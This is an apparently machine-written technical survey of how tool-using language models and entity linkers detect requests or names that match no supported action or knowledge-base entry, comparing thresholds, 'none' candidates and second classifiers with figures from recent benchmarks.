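# Knowing When a User's Request Matches No Supported Action

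## What it means for a request to match no supported action

Many computer systems turn a request in ordinary language into an action. A voice assistant matches each request to one of a fixed set of intents, such as setting an alarm, and runs the code for that intent. A large language model can instead work from a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and some parameters to fill in. The model either replies in text or writes a call, which the surrounding software executes. With either design, people will sometimes ask for something that no available action covers, and the system has to detect this.

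Sometimes a user's request matches none of the actions a system supports. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, had to find the area of a triangle. Its only tool was a body-mass-index calculator, which takes a person's weight and height. Gemma called the calculator anyway and passed the triangle's height, five metres, as the person's height. The call was correctly formatted, and ordinary software would have run it.

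A *supported action* is an intent, function or tool that the system can carry out, and the *action list* is all the supported actions available for a given request. Gemma's list had one entry. An *unmatched request* is one that no supported action, or permitted combination of them, would fulfil. The definition includes combinations because some tasks only look impossible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with no working tool for forwarding email, which can still forward a message if it can read the original and send a new one.

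Whether a request is unmatched depends on the list of supported actions as well as on the request. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) gives the example of a user asking a customer-service model about tomorrow's weather. The model may have seen many weather tools in training, but if this deployment has none, the request is unmatched, and any weather tool the model remembers would be unavailable.

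To *decline* is to take none of the supported actions, rather than picking the nearest one, and to tell the user so. The definition includes telling the user because otherwise they have to guess what happened. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran language-model agents on tasks where the right course was to hold back. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent did no damage but never told the user that it had stopped or why.

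A system can make two kinds of error. A *wrong action* is one that does not fulfil the request, whether or not a fitting action existed. A *false rejection* is declining a request that a supported action would have fulfilled. A system that declines everything never takes a wrong action but is useless, so neither error rate is a good measure on its own. The harm from these errors also varies considerably. Gemma's call would have returned a meaningless number, but *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a user who wants a refund from a model whose only tool transfers funds, where the nearest action moves real money.

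### Requests that look unmatched and are not

Liu, Zhang and colleagues illustrate a missing detail with a request to send "the patient's record" to an email address without saying which patient. The system supports this action, so it should ask for the patient's name. *ReIn* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) counts a request as unsupported when the system offers the action in principle but cannot accommodate the particular option the user wants. For example, if an airline's booking tool has no way to reserve a seat for a cello, a follow-up question won't help, because the user has left nothing out.

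An ambiguous request includes all the necessary details but has more than one possible meaning. "Clean up my Gmail" might mean archive, delete or unsubscribe, and a system could support all three. *Kaer* (2026), a system for replanning work among several agents, treats a request as ambiguous when an agent could act on either reading but cannot tell which one the user intended. When only one reading is supported, asking the user is still safer than acting on that reading, because the list of supported actions is not evidence of what the user meant. For example, an assistant that can archive but not unsubscribe might otherwise archive emails for a user who wanted to unsubscribe.

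A forbidden request matches a supported action, but a rule or a lack of permission prevents the agent from carrying it out. *Kaer* puts a refused login, a paywall or a failed authorisation in a different category from cases where no capability granted to the agent can perform the operation. Someone with the right credentials can clear a refusal, while a missing capability needs new software or a different grant. The distinction blurs when an administrator enforces a rule by deleting the tool from the list before the model sees it. The request then matches no action available to the model, so the user will get the reply "I can't do that" when the true answer is "you aren't allowed to". A related kind of request needs confirmation more than permission. Liu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post their own salary details to the company's Slack channel, with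 no sign of having thought about the consequences.

Some requests need no action at all. The request for the area of a triangle with a base of ten metres and a height of five is one of these. No listed tool matches it, but most language models can work out the answer, 25 square metres, unaided, so a bare "I can't help with that" would be a poor reply. Researchers handle this overlap differently. Malagnino and colleagues follow the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling, and check only whether the model made a call when it should have made none. Ross and colleagues also look at what the model does instead, letting it choose among four responses: call a tool, ask a follow-up question, say that it is unable to answer, or answer directly. They kept only questions that need live information, a database or some specialised tool, so any direct answer would be made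 up. In one of their examples, which shows how hard it can be to judge whether a tool matches, a model is asked for students' grades and has access to a database of student records that doesn't contain grades.

Model performance differs across these cases. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was doable and the other differed by a single change that made acting a mistake. A model scored on a pair only if it got both tasks right. The average score was 67% when the change was a gap in the tools, 51% for a missing parameter, 39% for an ambiguous instruction and 36% for a high-stakes action without adequate justification. A single overall score would hide most of this variation. How hard a gap in the tools is to spot depends heavily on which tools remain, so the 67% average doesn't mean that such gaps are easy to spot in general.

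### Why a system that must choose always names an action

Suppose a classifier gives each of three actions a raw score for how well it fits the request. To turn the scores into probabilities, most classifiers use a function called softmax, which raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of action $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The probabilities always sum to one, so some action always ranks highest. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the request has almost nothing to do with any of the three actions and the scores are −8, −9 and −10, the probabilities are the same. Lowering every score by ten multiplies each exponential and their sum by $e^{-10}$, so the factor cancels. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) gives a three-line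 proof of the general case. Softmax keeps the differences between the scores but discards their overall level, which in this example was the only sign that no action matched the request.

*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model trained on a question three times, with three different answers, to one trained on it three thousand times, with the answers split the same way. The two models can produce identical probabilities, although the second has a thousand times as much evidence. A low probability can also result from having learned many correct answers. When asked to name a president, a Llama 2 model gave its most likely first name a probability of only 0.377. Similarly, when a model chooses from a list of actions, a low top probability may mean that no action fits the request, or that two fit equally well.

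An obvious fix is to keep the raw scores, but it is less clear whether they can be trusted. The usual training objective depends only on the softmax output, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the objective. Ma and colleagues argue that training still constrains the overall level of the scores, and that a high raw score therefore reflects accumulated evidence. This is a claim about where training tends to end up, so it has to be checked for any particular model.

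Another repair is to add "none of these" to the list. With a fixed score of 0 in the example above, "none" gets a probability of about 0.08 when the actions score 2, 1 and 0, and the best action still wins with 0.61. When the actions score −8, −9 and −10, "none" gets more than 0.99. This works only because the example assumes that the absolute level of the raw scores is meaningful. In a real system, the scores, including the one for "none", have to come from training on examples. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) points out that developers can train an "other" class on the irrelevant inputs they have thought of, but nobody can collect all the rest.

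Software settings can also impose a forced choice. Anthropic's *define tools* page lists four values for the parameter that controls tool calling. With "auto", the default when a developer supplies tools, Claude may call a tool or not; with "any", it must call one of them; with "tool", it must call a particular one; and with "none", it can't call any. According to AWS's *ToolChoice* (2026), the equivalent "any" setting in Amazon's Bedrock service requires the model to request at least one tool and prevents it from generating text. Under such a setting, an unmatched request produces a wrong action unless the developer has added a tool for declining requests. Anthropic has withdrawn forced tool calls for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and attempting to force one returns an error.

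Gemma wasn't forced in this way, since it could have replied in text. Being allowed to decline evidently isn't enough, and Liu, Lin and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model tends to make the call anyway. In their example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only tool checks sales of Nintendo Switch games. The user has supplied the game title and region that the tool needs, so the request matches the tool's inputs but not its purpose.

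They built a set of 5,050 such mismatches and tested five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. When they paired requests with tools at random, the models made a call in fewer than 0.2% of cases. When the details of the request filled the tool's parameters, the rate was 10.5% to 41.9%, depending on the model. Adding more parameters that the request could fill raised it to as high as 90.4%. Swapping a single parameter for one the request did not mention cut the calls by 58% in one model and 83% in another, which is good evidence that the fit of the parameters was causing them. These are small models, and the main runs had step-by-step reasoning switched off where a model offered it, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. The triangle example fits the pattern loosely, since the triangle had a height and the calculator took one as a parameter.

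### Declining on a score

A system that may decline requests commonly decides when to do so by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. The *confidence score* is a number meant to be higher when the proposed action is more likely to be right. The system declines when the score is below the *threshold*. Raising the threshold prevents more wrong actions but causes more false rejections.

The top softmax probability is the confidence score that takes the least computation, and the arithmetic above explains its weakness. Bendale and Boult tried it on image classifiers, hoping they would give every known class a low probability when shown something unfamiliar. This happened for only a small fraction of the unfamiliar pictures. Setting a threshold helped somewhat but did not deal with artificial images designed to produce a confident answer.

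An uncertainty threshold would also have missed Gemma's triangle call. Malagnino and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty by its entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They set the threshold to block roughly the most uncertain 5% of calls on requests that did need a tool. The triangle call was more uncertain than 89% of those calls, so it fell below the threshold. They conclude that a model's uncertainty about its output and the fit between tool and request are separate quantities, and that a system should measure both.

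### What two older fields contribute

Entity linking is the task of matching a name in a text to its entry in a knowledge base, an organised collection of facts about people, places and things. Many names have no entry. An article may mention a village shopkeeper who shares a name with a famous footballer, and a linker that picks the footballer makes the same mistake as Gemma. Researchers label such a name NIL and treat "no entry" as an answer that can be right or wrong, with its own methods and error counts. The knowledge base corresponds closely to the action list, and the name to the request. The two fields have also begun to use the same kind of model, since some linkers are now language models. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (2025) uses token probabilities and entropy to estimate how far to trust such models' links, much as other work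 does for tool calls.

Selective classification is the theory of when a classifier should decline to answer. It describes the tradeoff between acting more often and acting wrongly less often, and Malagnino and colleagues describe their own task as a form of it. But the theory fits unmatched requests only loosely. In the standard setting, one of the available labels is correct and the classifier may fail to find it, so declining is a way to skip hard cases. An unmatched request has no correct label. Bendale and Boult made the same distinction between rejecting an uncertain prediction and rejecting an unknown class. An image classifier that sensibly declines to name a blurred shark can still label a photograph of rocks as a baseball, as theirs did before they modified it.

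## How entity linkers detect names with no entry

Most entity linkers follow three steps, as Sevgili, Shelmanov and colleagues describe in their survey *Neural Entity Linking* (2020). The linker first finds the *mentions*, the stretches of text that name something. It then retrieves a short list of candidate entries for each mention, because a knowledge base can hold millions of entries, too many to compare closely. Finally, it ranks the candidates by how well each one fits the mention and the surrounding text. Many linkers then link every mention to its top candidate. To output NIL, a linker needs a way to decide that even the top candidate is wrong.

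A linker can retrieve entries by the spelling of the name, by a list of known aliases, or by how often web pages have linked that name to each entry. Spelling alone often misses the right entry. When Sevgili and colleagues searched Wikipedia's article titles for "Big Blue", a nickname for IBM, the matches included a trail, a grass and a cave crayfish, but not the company. Many newer linkers retrieve with a *bi-encoder*, a pair of neural networks. One network turns the mention and its context into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each entry's description. The linker then retrieves the entries whose numbers are closest to the mention's. Many linkers then rank these entries with a *cross-encoder*, which reads the mention's context and one description together. A cross-encoder is usually more accurate than a bi-encoder, but running it on every entry would take too long.

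*Learn to Not Link* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example useful for comparing the methods. A 1996 news report about the European Union and British lamb has the byline Peter Blackburn. Wikipedia had entries for three people with that name: a Scottish bishop, a nineteenth-century member of parliament and an Australian badminton player. It had none for the journalist, so the right output is NIL.

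Suppose the ranker gives the politician a raw score of 0.5, the badminton player −0.8 and the bishop −3. The politician scores highest because the report is about politics. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns each raw score into a number between 0 and 1, here 0.62, 0.31 and 0.05. Unlike softmax, it treats each candidate separately, so all three numbers could be low. Sevgili and colleagues list four common ways for a linker to output NIL, which give different results with these scores.

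### An empty candidate list

The simplest method is to output NIL when retrieval finds nothing. This works for names that resemble nothing in the knowledge base, but it misses any name that an unrelated entry shares. For Blackburn, retrieval finds three people with his name, and the linker chooses the politician. The method also never outputs NIL if the linker retrieves with a bi-encoder, because a search for the 20 nearest entries always returns 20, however far away they are.

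The opposite error occurs when the entry exists but retrieval misses it. Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking*, tested existing linkers on MHERCL, a set of 2,370 mentions from English-language music periodicals of 1823 to 1900. About 30% of the mentions had no entry in Wikidata, the structured knowledge base that accompanies Wikipedia. Four of the linkers each returned no candidate for 64% to 84% of the mentions, so treating an empty result as a missing entry would have been wrong more than half the time. Three of the four also had to find the mentions themselves, and some of the empty results may be mentions they overlooked.

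### A threshold on the scores

A linker can instead output NIL when the best candidate's score is below a threshold. Zhu and colleagues set theirs to 0.5, so the linker wrongly accepts the politician's score of 0.62. A threshold of 0.65 would prevent this mistake, but it would also reject every correct link that scored between 0.5 and 0.65. The best threshold also varies between datasets, as *DELICATE* (2025) found with two sets of texts.

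Another version of the rule outputs NIL when the gap between the top two scores is small. Blackburn's gap is 0.31, so a linker that required a gap of 0.2 would again choose the politician, who is the wrong candidate but scores well above the next one. The rule can also reject a correct candidate when another entry scores almost as high. *It's All About the Confidence* (Santini, van Erp and Alam, 2026) points out that Wikidata has separate entries for Apollo and Phoebus, two names for the same god. A linker could score both highly, find almost no gap and output NIL even though the god has two entries.

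The University of Sheffield tried both rules in the Text Analysis Conference's 2011 competition, where 1,126 of the 2,250 mentions had no entry. Its system, described in *USFD at KBP 2011* (Burman, Jayapal and colleagues, 2012), retrieved candidates with the search engine Lucene and used Lucene's similarity scores, which can go well above 1. If the candidate list was empty, the system output NIL. Otherwise, it applied one of the two rules. The first output NIL if the best score was below 5.9, and the second did so if the gap between the top two scores was no more than 0.16. The team had learned both thresholds from the previous year's training data.

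The best-score rule chose correctly between NIL and linking for 72.2% of the mentions, and the gap rule for 52.7%. Always answering NIL would have scored 50.0%, only 2.7 points less than the gap rule. The published precision and recall are consistent with the number of mentions only if they describe the names that a rule accepted for linking. On that reading, the best-score rule wrongly rejected 372 of the 1,124 names with an entry, and the gap rule wrongly rejected 774. The best-score rule wrongly accepted 253 of the 1,126 names without an entry, and the gap rule wrongly accepted 290. Most of the difference in errors between the two rules therefore came from false rejections.

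### NIL as one of the candidates

The third method adds NIL to the candidate list and ranks it with the rest. If NIL gets a raw score of 1.2 for the Blackburn mention, softmax over the four scores gives NIL a probability of 0.61 and the politician 0.30, so the linker correctly outputs NIL. If NIL's raw score were 0.2, the politician would get 0.49 and NIL 0.36, so the linker would wrongly choose the politician. NIL's score acts as a threshold that can change from one mention to the next.

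The difficulty is in producing that score. A ranker scores an ordinary candidate by comparing its description with the text, and NIL has no description. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal the Unknown*, address this with a linker called BLINKout, which they built mainly for medical texts. BLINKout replaces the last candidate on the list with a special token that stands for NIL. Training on mentions with no entry adjusts the numbers that represent this token, much as it would for a new word. The same training also teaches the ranker to judge from the mention alone whether it has an entry, using the combined objective:

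$$L = L_{\text{rank}} + \lambda L_{\text{NIL}}$$

Here $L_{\text{rank}}$ penalises ranking the wrong candidate first, $L_{\text{NIL}}$ penalises misjudging whether the mention is NIL, and $\lambda$ weights the second penalty. The best value of $\lambda$ was between 0.01 and 0.25, depending on the dataset.

BLINKout also uses the synonyms recorded in medical knowledge bases. The entry for bradycardia, for example, lists "slow heart beat" as another name. A linker given only the official name could easily classify the everyday one as a condition with no entry, so better descriptions of the known entries make NIL predictions more reliable.

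This method needs training examples of names with no entry, and labelling them by hand is expensive. Dong and colleagues made some automatically in two ways. They deleted a random 10% or 20% of the entries from a knowledge base, which made every mention of a deleted entry NIL, or they replaced the knowledge base with an older version. SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of medical terms, had no entry for Curry-Jones syndrome until 2017, so a mention of it is NIL against any earlier version. Older versions give a more realistic test because the knowledge base really did once lack those entries.

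Tests on five datasets, covering clinical notes, biomedical publications and Wikipedia articles, compared BLINKout with linkers that used rules, thresholds or a separate classifier. BLINKout's F1 score for detecting names with no entry was up to nearly 40% better than that of the next-best method. F1 combines *precision* and *recall*, and is high only when both are high. Here, precision is the share of NIL outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of names with no entry that the linker labels NIL.

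### A second classifier

The fourth method lets the ranker choose a candidate and then asks a separate classifier whether to accept it. The classifier can use evidence that the ranker did not have. Suppose it has learned this formula for the log-odds that a link is right:

$$-1 + 4s + 2g - 4d$$

Here $s$ is the best score, $g$ is the gap between the top two, and $d$ is 1 if the person in the entry died before the date of the article and 0 otherwise. The politician died in 1870, so $d$ is 1 and the formula gives −1.90 for Blackburn. That is a probability of 0.13, so the linker outputs NIL. Without the date, the probability would be 0.89 and the linker would accept the politician. Using the date could also cause errors, since a 1996 article about parliamentary history might refer to the dead politician.

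Graciotti and colleagues compared several of these methods on a single linker. They started from BLINK, a widely used linker with a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder, and made it discard candidates of the wrong type or from after the document's date. They then tried different rules for NIL, both on the cross-encoder's scores and on the bi-encoder's scores alone. These are the F1 scores for linking as a whole on MHERCL, where a linker that always answered NIL would get 0.31:

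| Rule for NIL | Cross-encoder scores | Bi-encoder scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Never output NIL | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Threshold on the best score | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Threshold on the gap between the top two | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Classifier: logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Classifier: decision tree | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Which of the two thresholds works better depends on the scores they use. With the bi-encoder, a fixed threshold on the best score gave worse results than never outputting NIL, while the gap rule, which had done poorly at Sheffield, worked well. A rule for NIL therefore has to suit the scores that a particular ranker produces, and a result from one linker is weak evidence about another.

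Logistic regression did well with both sets of scores, but a classifier can also learn the peculiarities of its training data. Graciotti and colleagues trained their classifiers on HIPE-2020, a set of mentions from historical newspapers. With the cross-encoder's scores, the decision tree reached 0.77 on HIPE-2020, the best result of any method on that set, but only 0.59 on MHERCL. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, reached 0.64 on HIPE-2020 and 0.72 on MHERCL.

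### Missing entities and ordinary phrases

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two reasons a mention can lack an entry. The first is that it names a *missing entity*, as with Peter Blackburn the journalist, a real person whom the knowledge base leaves out. The second is that it is a *non-entity phrase*, an ordinary expression that happens to match the name of something. In their example, a sentence mentions the householder stage of life in Hinduism. Wikipedia has entries for a novel and a film called *The Householder*, but the sentence refers to neither.

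Existing datasets had few examples of the second kind, so Zhu and colleagues built one called NEL. They began with 1,000 Wikipedia entries that share a name with other entries, and left out any name that refers to one entry more than half the time. For each name, they took five passages in which Wikipedia's editors had linked it to an entry and five in which it appeared as plain text, assuming that a name without a link might have no entry. Three annotators read each passage and chose one of the candidates or NIL, and an expert settled the roughly 5% of cases where they disagreed.

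The researchers then removed the correct entry from the candidate list in a random tenth of the examples that had one. This *masking* imitates a person or thing too new to have an entry, though imperfectly, because anything they could mask was already well known enough for Wikipedia to cover. The finished dataset has 9,924 examples, of which 3,331 are NIL. About 83% of the NIL examples are non-entity phrases. The researchers also dropped any name with only one candidate, so the candidate list is never empty and the first of the four methods would detect nothing.

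Zhu and colleagues trained and tested several linkers on NEL, and did the same with AIDA, an older dataset of Reuters news articles in which most NIL mentions are missing entities. BLINK's cross-encoder, with a threshold of 0.5, was right on 88.9% of the NIL mentions in NEL but only 45.2% of those in AIDA. Only about 9% of the AIDA test mentions were NIL, so its accuracy over all AIDA mentions was still 79.6%, even though it missed most of the names that had no entry.

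Wrong labels explain some of the low AIDA figure. Zhu and colleagues checked 300 of AIDA's NIL labels by hand and listed 50 (17%) as errors, although their paper elsewhere gives the share as about 10%. For example, AIDA labels "EU" as NIL in the headline of Blackburn's report, so a linker that correctly chose the European Union would be marked wrong. But even if 17% of the labels are wrong, a perfect linker would still score about 83%, so most of the gap must have another cause.

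One possible explanation is that some kinds of NIL are easier to detect than others. The words around "householder" show that the writer doesn't mean a film, whereas a journalist called Peter Blackburn looks much like the other Peter Blackburns. Zhu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that cross-encoders may overfit, learning their training examples too closely. BLINK's bi-encoder got 69.6% of AIDA's NIL mentions right, well above the cross-encoder, but only 64.5% of the mentions that had an entry, compared with the cross-encoder's 83.1%. The training data and the mix of NIL mentions changed together in the experiment, so its results can't separate these explanations.

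Training on NIL examples had a clearer effect, and every linker became much worse at detecting NIL without them. A quarter of the available non-entity phrases restored most of the cross-encoder's accuracy, while the bi-encoder kept improving as the researchers added more. Leaving out the non-entity phrases altogether also reduced accuracy, so a linker does not fully learn to recognise them from examples of missing entities.

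Training the linkers to predict what type of thing a mention refers to also helped. One passage names a 1997 film, *Home Before Dark*, which had no Wikipedia entry, although an album of the same name did. The cross-encoder trained on types output NIL, while the other three versions chose the album. On AIDA, type information raised the cross-encoder's NIL accuracy from 45.2% to 58.5%.

### Language models that can answer "none"

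The linkers in these experiments are small by 2026 standards, and researchers now often use a large language model to make the final choice. The model reads the passage and can answer that there is no match, so this is a version of NIL as a candidate. It needs no special training because the prompt defines "none".

The simplest approach is to ask a language model for the entry directly. Graciotti and colleagues asked two models to name the Wikipedia page for each mention or answer NIL, without giving them any candidates. On MHERCL, GPT-4o mini got an F1 of 0.60 and Llama 3.3 70B got 0.61, both below the 0.72 of their modified BLINK with a threshold. BLINK had the advantage of human annotations giving each mention's type, such as person or building. Santini and colleagues later gave Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, a list of retrieved candidates for the English mentions in MHERCL,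 and it reached 0.70. Mistral Small is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, so the candidate list probably accounts for much of the improvement.

When a model chooses from a retrieved list, "none of the candidates" can mean either that the knowledge base has no entry for the name or that retrieval missed the entry. Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) studied the second case in *Select, Don't Train*. They gave language models 16 candidates for each mention and told them to answer "None of the candidates" if no candidate clearly matched. Every mention had an entry, so "none" was correct only when retrieval had missed it.

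When BM25, a standard word-matching search method, supplied the candidates, the correct entry was missing for 9.6% of mentions. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered "none" for 5.4%. Averaged over nine datasets, its precision was 75% and its recall 45%, so it was usually right when it answered "none", but it chose a wrong entry more than half the time when the correct one was missing. With a trained retriever, the correct entry was missing for only 4.9% of mentions, but precision fell to 59% and recall to 35%. Polat and colleagues note that the trained retriever's candidates tend to be more alike, which makes the choice harder. Precision would probably have fallen anyway, because the correct entry was missing less often.

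The models also made false rejections. For the mention "CHINA" in a news report, two retrieval methods returned 16 plausible but general entries, such as the country and the civilisation. GPT-5.4-mini answered "none", apparently because no description matched the context. After training on 1,000 examples, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had a different balance of errors, with 56% precision and 56% recall on the BM25 candidates.

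Santini and colleagues tried using a separate prompt to detect NIL mentions, those with no matching entry. Their system, MHEL-LLaMo, retrieves 20 to 50 candidates from Wikidata for mentions in historical texts. In one version, the language model receives a single prompt to choose a candidate, or to return an empty answer if none fits. In the other, the model first answers yes or no to whether any candidate matches. If the answer is no, the system outputs NIL. Otherwise, the model receives a second prompt to choose a candidate.

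The separate question helped mostly where many mentions had no entry (NIL). On NewsEye, a set of old newspapers in which 43% of mentions are NIL, it raised the F1 for linking from 0.49 to 0.56 in German and from 0.59 to 0.65 in French. On HIPE-2020, where 26% are NIL, it raised the English score from 0.67 to 0.72 but slightly lowered the German and French scores. Santini and colleagues conclude that a model given only one prompt is biased towards choosing some candidate, and that the separate question raises NIL recall. The overall scores are consistent with this, but they report NIL recall only for the best version on each dataset and language, so readers can't directly compare NIL recall between the two prompts.

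On AJMC, a set of nineteenth-century commentaries on Greek classics, only 2.4% of mentions have no entry, and adding the separate yes-or-no question made the results worse in all three languages. In French, F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.57. Santini and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when so few mentions lack an entry. Suppose the question catches 80% of the mentions with no entry and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. If 29% of 1,000 mentions have no entry, as in MHERCL, the model correctly rejects 232 mentions and wrongly rejects 71. If only 2.4% have no entry, it correctly rejects 19 and wrongly rejects 98. Its precision falls from 77% to about 16%, even though its error rates are the same.

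MHEL-LLaMo can also combine the language model with a threshold. If the retriever's best score is high enough, the system accepts that candidate without running the language model. This saves computation and helped with some of the newspapers, which mention many famous people and places. On MHERCL, however, it lowered the F1 for Italian mentions from 0.70 to 0.63. Many of the names there belong to obscure musicians, and the retriever could give the wrong candidate a high score, so the system skipped the step that might have output NIL.

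Results also differed between languages. Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 18% of the names with no entry in the Swedish newspapers, while Mistral Small detected 51% in the German ones and 56% in the French. Because the Swedish result comes from a different model, language may not explain the whole gap. All the models are small enough to run on one or two graphics cards, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

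Santini and colleagues examined 100 of the system's errors and found that in 18 of them it had identified the right person or thing. Annotators had labelled most of these mentions NIL (no entry), and the researchers attribute the mismatch largely to later additions to Wikidata. The test counted each of those correct links as a missed NIL, so the measured recall is somewhat too low.

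## Applying these methods to user requests

Most parts of an entity linker have a counterpart in an assistant that turns requests into actions:

| Entity linking | Turning requests into actions |
|---|---|
| A name mentioned in a text | A user's request |
| The knowledge base | The action list |
| An entry's description | A tool's name, description and parameters |
| Candidate retrieval | Tool retrieval |
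| Ranking the candidates | Choosing an action |
| NIL | Declining |
| A link to the wrong entry | A wrong action |
| NIL for a name that has an entry | A false rejection |

An assistant needs tool retrieval only when its action list is too long to fit in a language model's prompt. PayPal has more than 2,000 internal tools. Saha, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway*, report that loading every tool description used 70% of the model's context window before the user typed anything. Their system, SCOUT, searches the descriptions and gives the model the five best matches by default.

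### One request through the four methods

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) presents a test set for intent classifiers that includes the request "Create a contact labeled mom". None of the set's 150 intents covers this request, though one is for sending text messages. Suppose an assistant has a tool described as "send a text message to a contact", another for editing a to-do list, and none for adding contacts.

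The assistant could decline when retrieval returns an *empty candidate list*. Here, a keyword search would find the texting tool because its description contains the word "contact", and the assistant might text the user's mother. Keyword search can also cause the opposite error. At PayPal, which uses Microsoft Teams, a keyword search for a way to send a Slack message found nothing because no tool description mentioned Slack. SCOUT also searches by meaning, which found the company's tool for sending Teams messages. Saha and colleagues count this as a correct match, although a user who needed to reach people on Slack might disagree. But an assistant that searches by meaning never gets an empty list, just as a linker with a bi-encoder never does.

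With a *threshold*, the assistant declines if the best tool's score is too low. Lee (2026), in *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, tested this on 600 Korean and English requests and 70 actions that a device could carry out by itself. For 150 of the requests, the device should have taken no action and passed the request to a server. Another 60 were small talk. Lee used the word-matching method BM25 to score these 210 requests and compared them with supported requests that paraphrased the tool descriptions. A random supported request outscored a random one of the 210 only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using the gap between the top two scores instead lowered this to 57%.

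For example, "Let mum know I'm running late" is a request for the texting tool but shares hardly any words with its description, so it could easily score lower than the unsupported request "create a contact labeled mom". Any threshold that rejected the contact request would then reject the text message too.

The assistant could instead rank *"none" as one of the candidates*. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) adds an option called `generate_response` to every list of tools and trains a language model to rank it with the rest. The model should rank it first if no tool helps, as with the contact request, and otherwise just below the useful tools. Each training request appears twice, once with a suitable tool on the list and once without, so the model can't learn the answer from the request alone. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 90% of the time, compared with 60%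 after training on only one example from each pair, though the smaller training set may explain some of that difference. Choosing `generate_response` only means replying in text, and the reply would still have to tell the user that the assistant hasn't added the contact.

Training examples without a suitable tool are scarce. *MassTool* (2025) reports that existing datasets for tool retrieval contained only requests that need a tool, and it adds 31,229 that need none. These cover only part of the problem, because other requests, such as adding a contact, may need a tool that the system lacks.

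Finally, a *second classifier* can check the proposed action. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes such a check for agents that operate software. Before any action that changes something, a model receives the task, the proposed call, the software's current state and the actions so far, and outputs yes or no. The system blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold. In the contact example, the model would receive a request to add a contact along with a proposed text message.

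A system can also run this check before choosing a tool. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) uses a small classifier, trained on 2,400 combinations of a request and a set of tools, to estimate the probability that the tools can satisfy the request. If the probability is below 0.70, the system passes the request to a person.

Lee used a text encoder to decide whether any action fit the request and left the choice of action to BM25. BM25 alone had acted on 134 of the 150 requests that should have gone to the server. With the encoder, that number fell to 12. Lee's final version also asked the user to confirm doubtful choices, and in a simulation where the user always answered correctly, it acted on 9. But it sent 224 requests to the server in all, at least 83 of them needlessly.

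Lee wrote all the requests. Length alone separated the supported paraphrases from the other requests 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the encoder and less than 74% for every BM25 score. Requests from real users may not differ in length this way, so these results could be optimistic.

### Where the correspondence fails

A linker only has to choose the right entry, but an action usually also needs *arguments*, the values that fill its parameters. The Llama model that He and colleagues trained chose the right tool 90% of the time but got the parameter values right only 78% of the time. Software can catch some of these errors. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks that the tool exists, that the call uses its parameter names and includes the required ones, and that each value has the right data type. Gemma's call to the body-mass-index calculator would pass all of these checks. Lee's results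 leave out arguments, so a text message to the wrong person would count as correct.

A request may also need several actions together, whereas a name normally refers to one entry. *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) therefore shortlists individual tools and then scores every set of shortlisted tools up to a maximum size. Shortlisting greatly reduces the number of sets to score, since ten tools make 175 sets of up to three, while Lee's 70 actions would make 57,225. But it could drop a tool that is useful only in combination with others. For example, a tool for reading email may score poorly for a request to "forward" a message, even though an agent with no forwarding tool would need it.

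Whether a request is unmatched can depend on whether the system can combine actions. Fifty of the requests that Lee's device should have passed on had several steps, and eight of those needed only actions that the device supported. Lee's device takes one action per request, so passing on those eight was correct, but a system that could carry out actions in sequence should have accepted them.

A tool may also support only part of a request. He et al. give the example of a user who asks for the best restaurants in New York and their cuisines, when the only relevant tool lists restaurants without cuisines. Their training ranks such a tool above `generate_response`, so the model learns to call it. That seems reasonable for a search, provided the model tells the user what is missing, but it would be a poor rule for a payment. Saha et al. also give credit for partial matches. When they searched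 for a way to look up a wiki article, SCOUT's top result was a tool for a different knowledge base, and they counted it as a hit. They excluded from the scores four requests that had no tool at all, such as taking a screenshot, so their results don't show how well a system would decline.

The greatest difference is in how much harm an error can do. A wrong action may delete a file or send a message, whereas a wrong link mislabels a text, which an editor can correct later. Of Lee's 70 actions, 51 change something on the device. The reason to hold back may also appear only after the agent has started using its tools, as it did in 97 of the 263 pairs of tasks that Liu, Zhang and colleagues used.

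### Out-of-scope requests and CLINC150

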